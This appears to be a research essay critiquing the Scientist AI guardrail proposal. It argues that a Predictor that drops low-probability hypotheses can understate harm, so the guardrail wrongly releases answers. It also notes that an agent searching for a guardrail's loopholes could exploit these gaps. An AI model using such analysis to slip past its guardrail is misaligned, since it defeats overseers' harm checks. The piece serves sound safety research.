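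Bengio and colleagues derive epistemic caution from Assumption 4.13, which says that $Q$ converges to $p$ on deployment queries. More precisely, the share of queries with error above $\delta_t$ goes to zero during training, and so does $\delta_t$ itself. Once $\delta_t$ is below $\rho/2$, every failure has an error above $\delta_t$, so the share of failures also goes to zero. The proof is correct, but it assumes the convergence that a dropped hypothesis would prevent. A mean-field fit to well-separated modes does not satisfy the assumption, however long it trains.

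Remark 4.15 adds that the guarantee holds on average over queries, so after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare ones. Losing C barely changes the average harm of action 2, which falls from 0.0136 to 0.0133. If one query in 10,000 resembled action 1 and the rest resembled action 2, the Predictor would be accurate on 99.99% of queries.

An agent that searches for actions the guardrail permits could make the rare queries common. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Bengio said that an agent trained separately from a guardrail might find its loopholes, and that a fully adversarial contest would be hopeless. He plans to train the two together so that the agent avoids cases where the guardrail is uncertain. The 2026 paper does not cover adversarial queries.

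### A guardrail that averages over theories

Before releasing an answer, the system compares the probability of a harmful event $H$ if it releases the answer with the probability if it withholds it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns a 55% probability to the steps working, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction.

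Definitions 5.9 and 5.11 measure the increase in log-odds:

$$\Delta=\max\{0,\ \mathrm{logit}\,Q(H\mid\text{release})-\mathrm{logit}\,Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\},\qquad \mathrm{logit}(r)=\log\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The system withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold. Both probabilities are averages over all theories. Since this guardrail takes no maximum, it doesn't use the plausible set or the associated bounds.

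Suppose the probability of harm is 1% if the system withholds its answer, and releasing it carries the same risks as action 1. With the exact posterior, $\Delta$ is 1.15, so releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by 3.2. Without C, $\Delta$ is 0.29 and the odds are multiplied by only 1.3. A guardrail that withholds any answer that would double the odds of harm correctly withholds this one under the exact posterior, but wrongly releases it when C is missing.

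Dropping a theory lowers the average much less here than it lowers the maximum over plausible theories, but averaging gives less protection when the harm is rarer. Suppose the baseline risk is one in a million, and releasing the answer leaves that risk unchanged under A and B but causes harm with probability 0.9 under C. The exact average is then 0.018 and $\Delta$ is 9.8, so almost any threshold would stop the release. Without C, $\Delta$ is zero and no positive threshold would stop it.

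### Hypotheses that the Explainer never proposes

The Predictor can answer directly, or it can average over latent statements, whose truth nobody has observed. A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that seem relevant to the query, and the Predictor judges how probable they are. If $z$ is the statement that theory C is true, the correct average for action 1 is

$$p(H)=p(z)\,p(H\mid z)+p(\text{not }z)\,p(H\mid\text{not }z)=0.02\times0.90+0.98\times0.0133=0.031 .$$

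If the Explainer never proposes $z$, this calculation doesn't happen. The network might still include C's contribution in its direct estimates, but has less chance to learn it, because the Predictor learns about unobserved statements during training by assigning probabilities to the ones the Explainer proposes.

Proposing $z$ every time may not be enough either. By Definition 4.3, the truth values of the latent statements are samples from the Predictor. If the Predictor correctly gives C a probability of 2% and the answer is an average over 20 samples, there is a 67% chance that C is false in all of them, which makes the answer 0.013.

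Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI* that the component that generates hypotheses can meet a lower safety standard because a neutral estimator checks its output. This check is a good defence against spurious hypotheses, which the estimator can reject, but it doesn't help with omitted hypotheses, which never reach the estimator.

Requirement 4.6 offers some protection. The training data record most text as a claim by a particular source, and when a query involves someone's claim that $x$, the Explainer must include "$x$ is true" among the latent statements. The Predictor therefore has to evaluate theories that people have written down. But the requirement doesn't make the Explainer include the same theory when a later query about harm doesn't mention it, and it doesn't help with theories that nobody has proposed.

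Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 proposal that training can miss modes. They compare the search to a visually impaired person trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They recommend supplying all existing scientific theories as candidates, but accept that better ones may remain undiscovered. They also propose confidence intervals and stricter thresholds, mainly to address errors in the shape of a mode that training has already found.

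### Many wrong answers from one missing theory

The safety argument asks how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. The exact posterior determines how much harm to expect. Theorem 5.26 divides Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss and states that, at every training step,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\ \le\ C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} .$$

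$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialization, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can multiply that fraction within a band. The proof sums over the bands, so the result is useful only if the product $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$ is small.

Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if it misjudges 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, independently of the others, the fraction making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. Bengio (2025) makes a similar calculation for Go in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If only 1% of moves are good, random play has a $10^{-200}$ chance of finding 100 good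 moves in a row.

The paper presents the chatbot figure as an illustration and says that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if the Predictor has dropped a hypothesis, its errors could be far from independent. This objection is an inference from the earlier examples, not a claim in the paper. Suppose the danger at all 10,000 turns depends on one theory, that a certain kind of reassurance gradually makes users worse. A Predictor that has dropped this theory underestimates the risk at every turn. If this happens in one training run in 100, then one run in 100 produces a Predictor that makes all 10,000 errors, even if it has no goal.

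The same problem affects the geometric argument in the paper's appendix. In its simplest version, the Predictor's errors form a vector with one entry per query, pointing in a random direction. Suppose there are a million queries and 10,000 of them matter for a particular harm. On average, those 10,000 account for 1% of the total squared error. The appendix's bound puts the chance that they account for 2% or more at about $10^{-850}$.

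Now suppose the million answers depend on 100 theories, with 10,000 answers for each, and that all answers based on the same theory have the same error. The 10,000 answers that matter still account for 1% of the squared error on average, but the chance that they account for at least 2% is now about 16%, because there are only 100 independent errors.

Bengio and colleagues recognize in Remark B.4 that the sparsity can disappear if the harmful errors lie in directions along which the loss hardly changes. Dropping a low-weight hypothesis could be such an error, since reverse KL hardly penalizes it.

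The paper excludes harms from honest but uncoordinated mistakes, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls "one-off honest mistakes". Dropping a theory is an honest mistake with coordinated effects, so this exclusion doesn't seem to cover it.

### The authors' replies

One of the answers Bengio and colleagues give to the worry about approximation error is that their bound applies whether the harmful pattern comes from a hidden goal or from ordinary approximation error. This is correct, because the definition of a dangerous Predictor doesn't involve goals. $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$ therefore has to be small even when dropped hypotheses are included, and the calculation that assumes independent errors doesn't establish that.

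The 2026 Scientist AI safety case also argues that dangerous Predictors should be rare at every loss level, because broad errors usually raise the loss and move a Predictor into a different band, while localized errors seldom form the pattern that would make it dangerous. But dropping a theory can change many answers while barely raising the loss. If $J$ used forward KL on each answer, reporting a probability of 0.031 as 0.013 would add 0.009 nats to the loss on that answer. If 1% of the training weight were on queries with this error, $J$ would rise by only 0.00009 nats.

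The 2026 Scientist AI safety case argues that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. That removes one incentive to underestimate harm, but minimizing reverse KL can drop hypotheses without using any information about consequences. If theories that predict catastrophe tend to have little posterior weight, a method that tends to drop low-weight theories would tend to produce dangerous Predictors. The paper allows for accidental correlations like this one but predicts that their effect will be limited.

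The paper relies on safety margins and abstention to handle the errors that remain. If the Predictor's error is at most $\delta$, the guardrail can allow for it, and a margin of 0.018 would be enough for action 1. But $\delta$ is hard to know. An estimate based only on the Predictor's own samples could miss the same theory, just as k-hat misses a distant mode. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that the system would estimate how far to trust each answer and reject unreliable queries, though the mathematical guarantees don't require this. The paper leaves an explicit estimator of the error in deployment risk to future work.

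Readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small can use a simpler result in the appendix. As $Q$ converges to $p$, the system becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior, which the paper assumes is safe enough. This result doesn't need the argument about rare Predictors, but it depends entirely on convergence.

### An experiment that could decide

Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors from independent random starts, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous Predictors. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Bengio and colleagues also suggest testing whether quantities available to the optimizer, such as gradients, predict which Predictors are dangerous.

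An experimenter could test the objection about dropped hypotheses on a problem with a known posterior, such as the five-variable causal graphs. They would choose a group of graphs that together have 2% of the posterior probability, write 20 harm queries whose answers depend on that group, train 1,000 Predictors, and record which answers are less than half the correct value.

Suppose each answer is too low in 5% of runs. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are too low in the same run is about $10^{-26}$. If the errors all come from dropping the same group of graphs, all 20 should be too low together in about 50 of the 1,000 runs. Comparing Predictors with similar losses would show whether the loss distinguishes the dangerous ones from the rest, and repeating the test with on-policy and off-policy training would show how much the sampling affects the results.

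Finding no such run would be encouraging but much less conclusive. Finding none in 1,000 runs would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%. The paper acknowledges that such searches can refute the claim that these runs are rare but can't certify it.
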